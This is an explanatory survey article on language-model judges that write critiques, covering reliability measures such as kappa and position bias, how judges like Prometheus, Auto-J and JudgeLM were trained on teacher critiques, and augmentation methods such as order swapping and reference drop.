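# Judge models that write critiques: do written reasons make automated scores more reliable?

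## What a critique-writing judge is and how its reliability is measured

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that evaluates text written by another model or a person, called the candidate response. Its verdict is its final decision, either a score for one response or a choice between two. Many judges now also write a critique, a written assessment of the response that gives reasons. Developers use judges to rank models on benchmarks, to pick the best of several drafts, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained is called the policy. A critique takes longer to generate than a verdict alone. Developers accept the extra time because they hope that a judge that states its reasons will score more accurately, and that people will find its scores easier to check.

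Models became graders because the alternatives were either expensive or poorly suited to open-ended tasks. A request such as "explain this lease to a first-time tenant" has no single right answer. Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words that an output shares with a reference text. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe these metrics as fast and consistent but weak on tasks like story writing, where two good answers may have few words in common. Expert graders do much better, but they are expensive and sometimes disagree with each other. Models cost less. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a set of 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for judicial posts, using one judge model to grade another model's answers cost between $4.43 and $5.91. Early results were also encouraging. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench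 and Chatbot Arena*, found that strong models matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. They called the method "scalable and explainable", although the agreement rate doesn't show that it is explainable.

### Three kinds of evaluator

A scalar reward model outputs a number for each response and nothing else. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, explain the usual construction. Developers take an existing language model, swap the layer that predicts the next word for one that yields a single number, and train the result on trios of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores, r₁ and r₂, into the probability that people prefer the first response:

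P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 4.5 means nothing by itself. Training pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's.

A reward model's score doesn't show why the model gave it. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) show a reward model scoring three answers about Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. A longer version of the false sentence received 4.66. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher score to the extra length. They are probably right, but they had to infer this because the model outputs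 only a score. *R1-Reward* (2025) makes the same criticism of scalar rewards in general and adds that they waste the written explanations that careful human annotators provide.

A verdict-only judge is an ordinary language model prompted to name a winner or give a score. Gu and colleagues reprint a prompt for comparing two summaries of a news article that tells the model it doesn't need to explain its reason. Such a judge needs no special training, but its answer, like a scalar score, comes with no explanation.

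A critique-writing judge gives reasons as well as a verdict. Zheng and colleagues used a prompt, reproduced in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that instructs the model to compare two responses, give a short explanation, and only then print a letter for the winner or for a tie. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so the critique can affect the verdict only if it comes first.

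When a developer uses a critique-writing judge's verdicts for training or selection, the judge is called a generative reward model, though papers define the term differently. *RightDiff* (2026) reserves it for judges with special training and lists off-the-shelf prompted models separately. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) includes prompted judges and calls them the most common type. It also describes a hybrid that writes a critique and then outputs a scalar.

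Any judge that works from a prompt can score one response at a time (pointwise judging) or pick the better of two (pairwise judging). Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *From Generation to Judgment* that lists of more than two are also possible. Gu and colleagues report that models agree with people more closely on pairs than on scores. But a pairwise winner can mean very little. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI models pairs of good answers to 29 tasks. The models named winners when asked which answer was better, but when they scored the answers one at a time, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, with no significant difference.

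### What a critique might add

In an invented example, the prompt is a question about what a 40-euro lamp costs after a shop cuts its price by 25% and then raises the new price by 25%. The candidate response is "Forty euros again, because the rise cancels the cut." The judge writes this critique: "The response treats the two percentages as equal amounts. The cut takes off 10 euros and leaves 30. A quarter of 30 is 7.50, so the lamp costs 37.50. The response is clear, but wrong." The judge then gives the response a score of 2 out of 10.

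People make three separate claims about a critique like this. The first is that it makes the verdict more accurate, because a judge that has already calculated 37.50 is more likely to give a low score than one that must give a score immediately. The second is that it lets a reader check the verdict by redoing the sum. The third is that it helps someone improve the response by showing which step went wrong. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists explanations and suggestions for refinement among the attractions of critiques.

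A judge can give a good score with a bad critique, or a bad score with a good critique. It might rightly give the lamp answer a 2 but blame a currency conversion that nobody made. Or it might do the sum correctly and still give an 8. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation reported something like the second case in *Judge Reliability Harness*. In early runs on a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 frequently returned a score that did not fit its own written reasoning, and they replaced it with another model for that test. A critique may also be entirely true but have played no part in producing the score, which is the problem of faithfulness.

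So each claim needs its own evidence, because a high accuracy score doesn't show that critiques make verdicts checkable or improve responses. To test whether critiques make a judge more accurate, researchers have to run the same judge with and without the critique and compare both sets of verdicts with labels they trust. To test checkability, they have to establish that the reasons are true, that the reasons produced the verdict, and that readers who see them catch more bad verdicts than readers who don't. To test whether critiques improve responses, they have to use the critiques to revise responses and measure whether the revisions are better.

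### Where the reference labels come from

Most published evidence concerns accuracy and comes from a handful of benchmarks. MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, contains human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, with ties allowed. RewardBench contains 2,985 trios of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, covering chat, safety and reasoning. The chosen response is better for a reason that a person can verify, such as a bug or a false statement in the rejected one. RM-Bench pairs right and wrong answers to 1,327 prompts, with each answer in short, detailed, and detailed and formatted versions, so that the wrong answer sometimes looks more polished than the right one. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to hard questions: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

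In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue that hurried crowdworkers assessing a difficult proof or program prefer the answer that sounds plausible or runs longer, so measuring a judge by its agreement with them rewards the wrong qualities. They take their labels from answer keys and automatic checks instead. They sampled several answers to each question from a single model, GPT-4o, and kept the questions that it answered correctly only some of the time. Because the same model wrote both answers in a pair, their style reveals little about which one is correct.

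*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer among four, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

### Agreement, correlation and kappa

The simplest measure of a judge's reliability is raw agreement, the share of its verdicts that match the reference label. When the label records an objectively correct answer, raw agreement is the judge's outcome accuracy.

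For scores on a scale, researchers often report correlation instead. For *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal work, three legal experts graded a sample of responses, and the researchers chose the judge whose scores correlated best with theirs. Correlation measures whether two graders' scores rise and fall together, not whether they match, so a judge that scores every essay two points above the experts still correlates perfectly with them. Dev and colleagues give a real example from student essays scored on a six-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.935 with the reference scores, but it gave the expected score only 40% of the time on ten essays that a model had paraphrased without changing their meaning.

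Raw agreement has a different weakness, which is that two graders agree fairly often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a human agree on 80% of pairs, and each chooses response A 70% of the time. If they chose independently, both would pick A in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both would pick B in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree 58% of the time by chance. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means their agreement is roughly halfway between chance and perfect. The 80% figure looks more impressive because it includes the agreement expected by chance.

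Kappa can be misleadingly low when one label dominates. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in conversations with chatbots, a judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 79% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.31. Chance agreement was about 70%, which left little room for the judge to do better. It makes sense to report both raw agreement and kappa.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) makes the largest comparison of raw agreement and kappa, using about 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, and matched the human label on 84.9% of pairs. By this comparison, raw agreement badly overstates how well judges tell better responses from worse ones.

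The gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench is more likely due to ties than to chance agreement, the explanation Norman and colleagues give. With three equally common labels (A, B and tie), chance agreement is one third, so 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Their raw figure excludes every pair that the human voters called a tie, whereas their kappa seems to include those pairs, which would lower it considerably for a judge that seldom declares a tie. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap is about 10 points, close to what the chance correction alone would produce. The practical warning still holds, but only in the narrower sense that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench describes the pairs on which people had a clear preference.

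The choice of benchmark matters at least as much as the choice of measure. All 21 judges fall between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama 3.3 70B drops from fifth place to twentieth. Scores on JudgeBench have also risen quickly. In 2024 Tan and colleagues found GPT-4o only slightly better than guessing; in the 2026 runs Claude Opus 4.6 matched 95.6% of the labels, under a more lenient way of counting. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited built-in reasoning, the long working-out that some models write before they answer, in most of the models that have it, so these results are weak evidence about judges that reason at length.

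### Consistency and position bias

Repeat consistency is how stable a judge's verdicts are when someone repeats the same evaluation. Yagubyan asked each pairwise question 50 times and counted how often the verdict differed from that judge's own majority. The average was 13.6%, but the rate varied widely by task. The median was 4% with one judge and 6% with the other, while the worst task reached 56%. On average, it took a majority vote over 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. The study is small, and Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, which makes changes in verdict more likely. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, so some of the apparent noise may come from their order.

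Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears in the prompt. To detect it, researchers show the judge each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. A judge without the bias picks the first position half the time. If the verdict changes with the order, the procedure Li and colleagues describe counts it as a tie, while Tan and colleagues use a stricter rule and count it as wrong. *Judging the Judges* (2025), which covers 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations, found that the bias is not due to chance and that it depends strongly on the difference in quality between the two answers.

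High repeat consistency does not rule out position bias. A judge that always chose the first response would give identical verdicts on every rerun and would be worthless. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat consistency of any judge on MT-Bench, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It also had the strongest position bias, with its rate of choosing the first position 19 percentage points from an even split. Swapping the order of the responses changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the JudgeBench figure was about 2%.

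## Where the critiques used for training come from

In 2023 only large commercial models could grade open-ended answers well against a user's own criteria. Their owners could change them without notice, and they were expensive to use. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Prometheus* that grading a set of models on 1,000 test items with GPT-4 could cost more than $2,000. Researchers therefore began training small open models as judges. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, which further trains an existing language model on examples of the desired output, in this case critiques with scores.

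Developers first collect prompts and candidate responses, usually from several models of different ability so that the responses range from bad to good. They then get a critique and a score for each response, either from people or from a stronger model, known as the teacher. They discard records that look wrong and often remove some of those with the most common scores. Finally, they train a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the critique and the score as one continuous text. In the 40-euro lamp example, the student's input would be the question and the answer "Forty euros again", and its target text would be the critique with the calculation that gives 37.50, followed by the score of 2.

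Training minimises the usual loss for language models, next-token prediction (a token is a word or a piece of one):

L = −Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | x, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the student's full input, and w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the critique followed by those of the score. The correct next token adds 0.11 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the student gave it 0.1. The sum has one part for the critique given the input and one for the score given the input and the critique.

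The formula gives every token equal weight. If a critique runs to 150 tokens and the score is a single digit, the score supplies one term out of 151, so most of the training goes into reproducing the teacher's wording. To correct this, Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model*, kept the exact loss for scores and formatting but required only that each predicted token in the explanation be close in meaning to the target. The average error on a five-point scale fell slightly, from 0.684 to 0.673 on one benchmark and from 0.676 to 0.652 on another.

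### Critiques written by people

In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on critiques written by people. Most of the critiques came from Stack Exchange and 16 question-and-answer forums on Reddit. The researchers treated a post as the question, a comment as the answer and a reply to that comment as the critique. To find replies that assessed the answer, they searched for words such as "wrong" and "agreed", and for cases where the answerer later edited the answer. As a rough check on truth, they kept a reply that claimed to find an error only if it had more net votes than the answer it criticised.

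They also paid expert reviewers to find errors in model outputs, giving them a correct answer for comparison. This produced 1,317 usable critiques at a quoted price of $8 each, or about $10,500 in total. The whole training set had about 8,000 examples.

When people compared critiques of 352 answers, Shepherd won 49.6% of the time against ChatGPT, effectively a tie. It gave very helpful advice more often than ChatGPT did, but it was also wrong more often about whether the answer was correct. Shepherd won 59.7% of the time against SelFee, which used the same base model and was trained on 178,000 examples generated by ChatGPT. This is some evidence that a small set of human critiques works better than a large set of generated ones, though the two datasets also differed in many other ways.

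Forum replies can be rude, which is a drawback in training data. One of the training examples, about a web browser, begins "You are obviously wrong". Shepherd also doesn't give a score, so a developer has to interpret its text before using it as a reward or comparing its verdicts with reference labels.

### Critiques written by GPT-4

Most other developers used GPT-4, which could write thousands of critiques in a uniform format. *JudgeLM* (2023) compares this to knowledge distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one.

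In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) built Auto-J, a judge with 13 billion parameters that handles both single responses and pairs. They sorted real user requests into 58 scenarios, such as planning or writing code, and wrote 332 criteria by hand to guide GPT-4's assessments. The pairs came from public datasets in which people had already chosen the better response. They dropped any record in which GPT-4's verdict contradicted the human choice. They needed this filter because GPT-4 matched the human label on only 61.9% of the 1,392 pairs in their own test, which allowed ties as a third option. They ended up with 3,436 judgments of pairs and 960 judgments of single responses, which had no human scores to check against.

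In early trials, Auto-J's developers gave the student model the criteria along with each response, but its critiques often just paraphrased the criteria. They then removed the criteria from its input so that it had to learn them from GPT-4's critiques. Auto-J agreed with people on 54.8% of the test pairs, compared with 29.0% for the chat model it was built on. PandaLM, an earlier judge, reached 38.9%, although it was trained on more than 300,000 examples, according to Wolfe's *Finetuning LLM Judges for Evaluation*. The test drew on the same sources as Auto-J's training data, which probably widened its lead.

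Kim and colleagues designed Prometheus to apply any scoring rubric a user might write, such as whether an answer suits a child. They wrote 50 rubrics, had GPT-4 expand these to 1,000, and had it write 20 instructions for each rubric. For every instruction, GPT-4 wrote five responses with matching critiques, one for each score from 1 to 5. That made 100,000 responses, spread evenly over the scores.

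In this procedure, GPT-4 starts with a score rather than an existing response. Given a score of 2, for example, it has to write a response that deserves a 2 and a critique that explains why. If the response turns out better than intended, the critique still has to justify the 2. The student then learns the opposite order, writing the critique before the score.

On 45 rubrics, the 13-billion-parameter version of Prometheus had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. Some of the test items came from the same procedure as the training data, and the judges also received a reference answer that would score a 5, which makes the task easier.

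People also liked the critiques these student models wrote. Human raters preferred Prometheus's critiques to GPT-4's in 58.67% of comparisons, although Kim and colleagues had only nine raters, split across three such matchups between models. For critiques of single responses, people preferred Auto-J to GPT-4 by 46.1% to 36.2%, with the rest ties. Yet Auto-J was clearly worse than GPT-4 at picking the better of two responses. This shows that a popular critique is poor evidence of an accurate judge, though the two Auto-J tests used different tasks and so don't prove that readers overlook bad verdicts.

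### What the successors changed

Auto-J and Prometheus are now of historical interest, and later systems mostly expanded what a judge could do. Prometheus scored only single responses. Prometheus 2 added pairwise judging and used weight merging, which combines the parameters of separately trained models into one.

In *Praetor*, Leng, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on about 947,000 judgments, more than 200 times as many as Auto-J used. The judge has 7 billion parameters and works in Chinese and English, with or without criteria from the user. The questions came from existing collections, including UltraFeedback. Two models each wrote a critique and a verdict for every item, and the team kept only items on which the verdicts agreed. This filter catches random errors but not mistakes that both models make. The team also removed critiques that didn't fit their own verdicts. Human reviewers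 gave a sample of 100 critiques and verdicts an average score of 2.76 out of 3.

The same paper tests how well judges perform on data unlike their training data. On Feedback Bench, which Kim and colleagues built the same way as Prometheus's training data, the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus has a correlation of 0.85 with the reference scores and Prometheus 2 has 0.88, both ahead of GPT-4o mini at 0.75. On FLASK, a benchmark built differently, their correlations drop to 0.47 and 0.48. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer general chat model not specially trained as a judge, has a correlation of 0.66 on both benchmarks.

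Praetor started from that same Qwen model, so comparing the two shows roughly what its training added. The correlation rose only from 0.66 to 0.69 on FLASK, but it rose from 0.56 to 0.66 and from 0.68 to 0.81 on two other benchmarks.

Hu and colleagues found that adding more training data can stop helping very early. To train their 14-billion-parameter judge, Themis, they generated about 22,000 user instructions across ten scenarios, collected responses from five models, and had GPT-4 assess a selection of them. After balancing the scores, they had 14,010 training records. On one benchmark, Themis's average error was 0.756 points, compared with 1.320 before training and 0.685 for GPT-4. On a second benchmark, with the kinds of instructions it had trained on, its error was 0.673, close to GPT-4's 0.664.

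Training on 800 records with a well-chosen mix of scenarios worked nearly as well as training on the full set, and adding more records at random didn't help. When they selected records by a measure of difficulty instead, adding more helped up to 3,200. They appear to have chosen the best mix by its results on the same benchmarks, which would inflate the small set's scores. Even so, the result fits their explanation that GPT-4's judgments contain flaws that more data of the same kind doesn't remove.

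Themis also differs from Prometheus in that its template puts the overall rating in the opening line, before the strengths and shortcomings, so those reasons can't affect the rating. Learning to write the reasons may still have made Themis a better judge.

### Reasons reconstructed from human scores

Many datasets contain human scores with no reasons, because writing reasons takes far longer than choosing a number. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the missing reasons with a reasoning model. They gave it the item and the original rating guidelines, sampled 16 attempts to reason to a score, and kept only the first that reached the human rating. They then trained a student model on that reasoning and the score together, using the loss given above.

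They tested this on eight kinds of rating, covering stories, student essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot answers. Their main measure was Kendall's tau, which compares how two graders rank the same items, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, the average tau for a student with 8 billion parameters rose from 0.197 to 0.281. With reasoning from gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.280. A second student, built on Llama, went from 0.151 to 0.216. Even after these gains, the judges agreed only weakly with people.

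Individual results also varied widely around the average. Tau rose from 0.177 to 0.463 for the complexity of short stories but fell from 0.275 to 0.048 for how engaging they were. Zhang and colleagues suspect the drop came from a shortage of good data for that rating, though they didn't test this.

To test whether the reasoning mattered, they trained the same base model on scores alone. Its tau was 0.191, slightly lower than before training. However, they trained the students with reasoning on each task separately and the one without reasoning on all tasks pooled, so the pooling may explain some of the difference.

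The method's weak point is that a matching score is only weak evidence of matching reasoning. Someone who picked at random from a five-point scale would hit the human rating at least once in 16 tries about 97% of the time. A reasoning model does better than random, but when it disagrees with people on an item, the filter will keep any attempt that reached the human rating by chance. Earlier researchers used the same kind of filter in mathematics, where lucky guesses are much rarer. In several of the datasets, the human rating is also the median of several people's scores, so there may be no single person whose reasons the model could have recovered. Zhang and colleagues themselves call a match "more likely (but not guaranteed)" to approximate human thinking.

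A side experiment suggests that reasons can be useful even if they aren't the annotator's own. Zhang and colleagues also used the reconstructed reasoning to rewrite the rating guidelines, and four commercial models using the new guidelines agreed somewhat better with people (tau rose from 0.316 to 0.361). They then tried explanations from a model that was given the human rating and had to justify it. On two of three tasks, guidelines based on these justifications gave a tau close to that from sampled reasoning: 0.376 against 0.370 for the correctness of chatbot answers, and 0.172 against 0.188 for the consistency of summaries. For story engagement, the tau was lower, at 0.330 against 0.380. Much of the benefit seems to come from text that plausibly connects an answer's features to its score.

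### What a student takes from its teacher

A student model trained to predict a teacher model's text also learns the teacher's mistakes. Filters like Auto-J's remove verdicts that people disagree with, but they don't catch bad reasons given for good verdicts.

Even correct labels can make a judge less accurate if one score dominates. In an early version of Themis's training data, about 56% of the single-response records had a score of 4, and the resulting judge gave far too many 4s. Its average error was 1.068, compared with 0.868 for GPT-4. After Hu and colleagues removed some of those records, the error fell to 0.908.

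Student judges also pick up their teacher's preferences. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured whether a judge taught by GPT-4 favours answers that GPT-4 wrote. They trained copies of Mistral-7B on the same items, one with critiques and verdicts from GPT-4 and another with critiques and verdicts from GPT-3.5. Their test pairs came from *OffsetBias* (2024), a study of judges that let style outweigh serious errors. In each pair, GPT-4 had deliberately written the worse response, for instance by going off topic or adding false facts, and another model had written the better one.

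The untrained model chose correctly in 32.2% of pairs, compared with 26.9% for the model trained on GPT-3.5's outputs and 18.2% for the one trained on GPT-4's. On two ordinary benchmarks of human preference, the model trained on GPT-4's outputs scored slightly higher than the one trained on GPT-3.5's, so a developer who looked only at those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

Liu and colleagues then kept only the training items on which both teachers had given the same verdict, so the two students differed only in the critiques they were trained on. GPT-4's student still did worse, at 18.0% against 23.0%. Because the gap had narrowed, they conclude that verdicts and critiques both carry the bias. But with a second training set the gap grew slightly, from 6.1 to 7.3 percentage points, which points more strongly to the critiques. In one example, GPT-4's critique praised depth and extensive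 citations, which are typical of its own answers. In another, the student favoured a vivid, knowledgeable answer and overlooked that it was off topic.

GPT-4 wrote every bad answer in the test, so it is hard to tell whether the student model favors GPT-4's writing in particular or polished writing in general. Either way, the student learned from the critiques to give weight to the wrong qualities.

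None of these studies measured whether students also copy a teacher's confident tone, but the training method gives good reason to expect it. The loss rewards the student for writing "the response contains a factual error" wherever GPT-4 wrote it, whether or not the student can recognise the error. A small model can learn the phrasing of an expert assessment much more easily than the expertise. Prometheus's data may make this worse, because GPT-4 wrote each critique to support a fixed score, so it had little reason to express doubt.

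Liu and colleagues reduced the preference bias by using a second, weaker model. It helped to filter out suspect verdicts, then listed the serious flaws in both responses and rewrote GPT-4's critique based on them. With GPT-3.5 as the second model, filtering the verdicts alone raised accuracy on the test pairs from 18.2% to 27.4%, and rewriting the critiques alone raised it to 33.5%. Doing both raised it to 39.1%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

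## How training judgments are multiplied and varied

During training, a judge picks up any pattern that helps it predict the target text, even one unrelated to quality. If the better response usually comes first in the training records, the judge learns to favour the first position. If every record includes a reference answer, the judge may do badly when a user doesn't supply one. If one teacher model wrote all the critiques, the judge learns that teacher's preferences, as judges trained on GPT-4's output did. More judgments of the same kind help only partly, and they cost money. The 100,000 GPT-4 judgments behind *JudgeLM* cost about $4,000. Developers therefore also use data augmentation, which means creating new training records by altering existing ones or by generating examples according to a plan.

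Augmentation might improve a judge's verdicts, its critiques, or both. Most of the evidence comes from ablations, experiments that leave out one ingredient and measure the difference, nearly always in the verdicts.

### Reversing the order of two responses

Position bias is still common in recent models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 cases, and in 794 of them the model picked the second one both times. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave contradictory verdicts on 25% of 1,120 pairs when the order changed, and Llama 3 8B did so on 76%.

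The usual remedy in training is swap augmentation. For each record, developers add a copy with the two responses exchanged and the judgment changed to match. Suppose that response 1 to the lamp question is "Forty euros again" and response 2 is "37.50". The original judgment and its swapped copy would then read:

- Original: "Response 1 treats the two percentages as equal amounts. Response 2 correctly gets 37.50. Winner: 2."
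- Swapped: "Response 2 treats the two percentages as equal amounts. Response 1 correctly gets 37.50. Winner: 1."

If a developer changes only the label, the copy reads "Response 2 correctly gets 37.50. Winner: 1." The critique now misdescribes both responses, and the verdict contradicts it. A student model trained on such records learns that a verdict needn't follow from its reasons. The *JudgeLM* procedure avoids this by swapping both the scores and the numbers the critique uses to refer to each answer. Swapping the numbers would still miss phrases such as "the former" or "the earlier answer", so a developer has to look for those as well.

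*JudgeLM* reports an ablation on a judge with 7 billion parameters, trained on 3,500 judgments and tested on about 5,000 pairs. Swapping the order of the answers in training raised the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders from 73.5% to 78.9%. Verdicts that shifted towards the first position fell from 19.8% to 15.3% of pairs, and those that shifted towards the second fell from 6.7% to 5.8%. Agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%. Swapping requires no new judgments, but it improved agreement less than adding judgments of new material did. Training on 10,000 judgments without swapping raised agreement to 78.9%, with about the same consistency (78.3%).

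*DashArena* (2026), a benchmark for models that build interactive data dashboards, has a cleaner test because it holds the amount of training constant. One copy of an 8-billion-parameter judge was trained on 255 pairs, four times each. Another was trained on the same pairs in both orders, twice per order. The copy trained without swapping gave the same verdict in both orders on 83.8% of pairs, compared with 93.9% for the other copy. Its agreement with people was only 1.0 point lower. The 95% interval for the difference in consistency is 1.0 to 19.2 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

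Together, these two ablations show that swapping makes verdicts depend less on order but does little for accuracy. It also works without anyone knowing which position a judge favours: judges trained without swapping favoured the first position in *JudgeLM* and the second in *DashArena*. *J1* (2025) goes further by putting both orders of a pair in the same training batch, so that the training can reward a judge for reaching the same verdict on both.

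### Adding and removing reference answers and rubrics

A small judge often lacks the knowledge to tell whether an answer is right. One fix is to add a reference answer, a good answer to the same question, to the judge's input. For *JudgeLM*, GPT-4 judged every pair of answers twice, once with a reference answer and once without, and its scores for most pairs differed between the two judgments. *JudgeLM* calls training on the data with references "reference support".

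This creates a new fault called format bias, in which a judge trained on one format may fail on the other. Reference drop is meant to address this by randomly replacing some records that have a reference with the matching records that don't. The table shows the results of each kind of training for the 7-billion-parameter judge. Each cell gives agreement with GPT-4, followed by the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders.

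| Training records | Tested without a reference | Tested with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Without references | 75.9%, 73.5% | 73.1%, 67.8% |
| With references | 75.7%, 73.4% | 80.2%, 81.2% |
| With references randomly removed | 76.9%, 77.1% | 80.4%, 81.2% |

The judge trained without references did worse when given a reference answer than when given none, and it favoured the answer in the first position much more heavily. A judge trained only with references and tested without them did about as well as one trained without them, although *JudgeLM* describes the mismatch between training and testing as a problem in both directions. Most of the benefit therefore came from adding references. Randomly removing some of them during training added about one point of agreement and four of consistency when the test had no reference.

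The full JudgeLM models combine swapping, reference support and reference drop with 100,000 judgments. Compared with plain models trained on the same number of judgments, they were more consistent at every size but agreed less often with GPT-4 when there was no reference. At 33 billion parameters, consistency rose from 87.9% to 91.4%, while agreement fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. At 7 billion, agreement fell from 83.7% to 81.1%. Part of the drop in agreement is probably due to learning two formats at once. But agreement with GPT-4 is also an imperfect measure, because GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on only 85.8% of pairs, so a judge that loses its position bias should disagree with some of its labels. On a separate test with human labels, the 33-billion-parameter model matched 75.2% and GPT-4 matched 66.5%, but *JudgeLM* doesn't report how a model without augmentation did on that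 test.

In *PHUDGE*, Deshwal and Chawla (2024) randomly removed rubrics as well. They trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model on the Prometheus data, in which every record has a rubric and a reference answer. They removed each independently with a probability of 50%, so about a quarter of the records kept both and a quarter kept neither. Performance on test items with familiar rubrics fell by about 1%. They say the resulting model was best at handling inputs that lacked the rubric, the reference answer or both, but they give no figures for that comparison.

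The model's correlation with GPT-4's scores was 0.93 on the test set that came with the training data, compared with 0.86 for the 13-billion-parameter Prometheus. On two sets built differently, its correlations were 0.41 and 0.38, while Prometheus reached 0.49 and 0.46. Random removal may well help a judge cope with missing inputs, but it didn't make this one reliable on unfamiliar material. The model also outputs only a number, so the experiment can't show how removal affects critiques.

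Removing the reference answer from a training example creates an extra problem for a judge that writes critiques. Suppose a training critique says "unlike the reference answer, the response ignores the second price change". If a developer deletes the reference answer from the input but leaves the critique unchanged, the student model learns to cite a document that isn't there. *JudgeLM* avoids this because GPT-4 wrote a separate judgment for each format.

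### Converting one kind of judgment into another

In *CRITIQUELLM*, Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023) rewrote the critiques instead. They collected 1,000 varied queries in Chinese, had ten models answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to grade the answers against a reference. To get a second version of each judgment, they asked GPT-4 to revise the critique so that it no longer mentioned the reference, and allowed the score to change by at most one point. The training set had 8,865 samples.

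When GPT-4, the teacher, graded without a reference, it scored most answers near the top or bottom of the scale, even with detailed criteria in the prompt. The conversion was meant to correct this, and the converted judgments kept the smoother spread of scores that GPT-4 gave when it had a reference.

A rewritten critique may still contain facts that GPT-4 took from the reference, a problem that Ke and colleagues don't discuss. In the lamp example, "the correct price is 37.50" would remain after the rewriting, and a student that can't do the sum would still learn to state the figure.

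A 2024 revision of the paper adds a way to convert pointwise judgments into pairwise ones. GPT-4 receives the query, two responses and the separate critique of each. It compares the responses on each criterion, then names a winner or declares a tie. It must not cite the original scores. If the scores are far apart, the higher-scoring response should win unless its critique contains an obvious mistake. If they are close, GPT-4 may choose the lower-scoring one as long as it explains why. One set of pointwise critiques can thus yield pairwise training data that mostly agrees with it. Converting pairwise judgments into pointwise ones is harder, because a preference between two responses doesn't show how good either of them is.

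The largest model Ke and colleagues trained in 2023, with 66 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.59 with human scores when it was given a reference and 0.43 when it wasn't. GPT-4's correlations were 0.63 and 0.50. The training method as a whole therefore worked fairly well, but these figures don't isolate the effect of the conversion.

Their experience contradicts *JudgeLM* on one point. They found that mixing records with and without references made the judge worse at both formats, so they trained a separate model for each. They give no numbers, and the two projects used different base models, languages and amounts of data. A developer who wants one judge for both formats would have to test whether mixing the records works.

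They also found that accuracy stopped improving once they had used about 60% of the training set for their 6-billion-parameter model and 80% for the 12-billion one. They suspect that data quality had become the limit.

### Writing a worse response on purpose

These techniques all start from existing judgments. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from instructions alone and builds pairs of responses in which the better one is already known.

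A model first answers the original instruction. It then writes a modified instruction, closely related to the original but for a different task, and answers that one as well as it can. The second answer serves as the worse response to the original instruction. For the lamp question, the modified task might be to find the price after a 25% cut and then a rise of 25% of the original price. The answer, 40 euros, would be well written and correctly reasoned but wrong for the original question.

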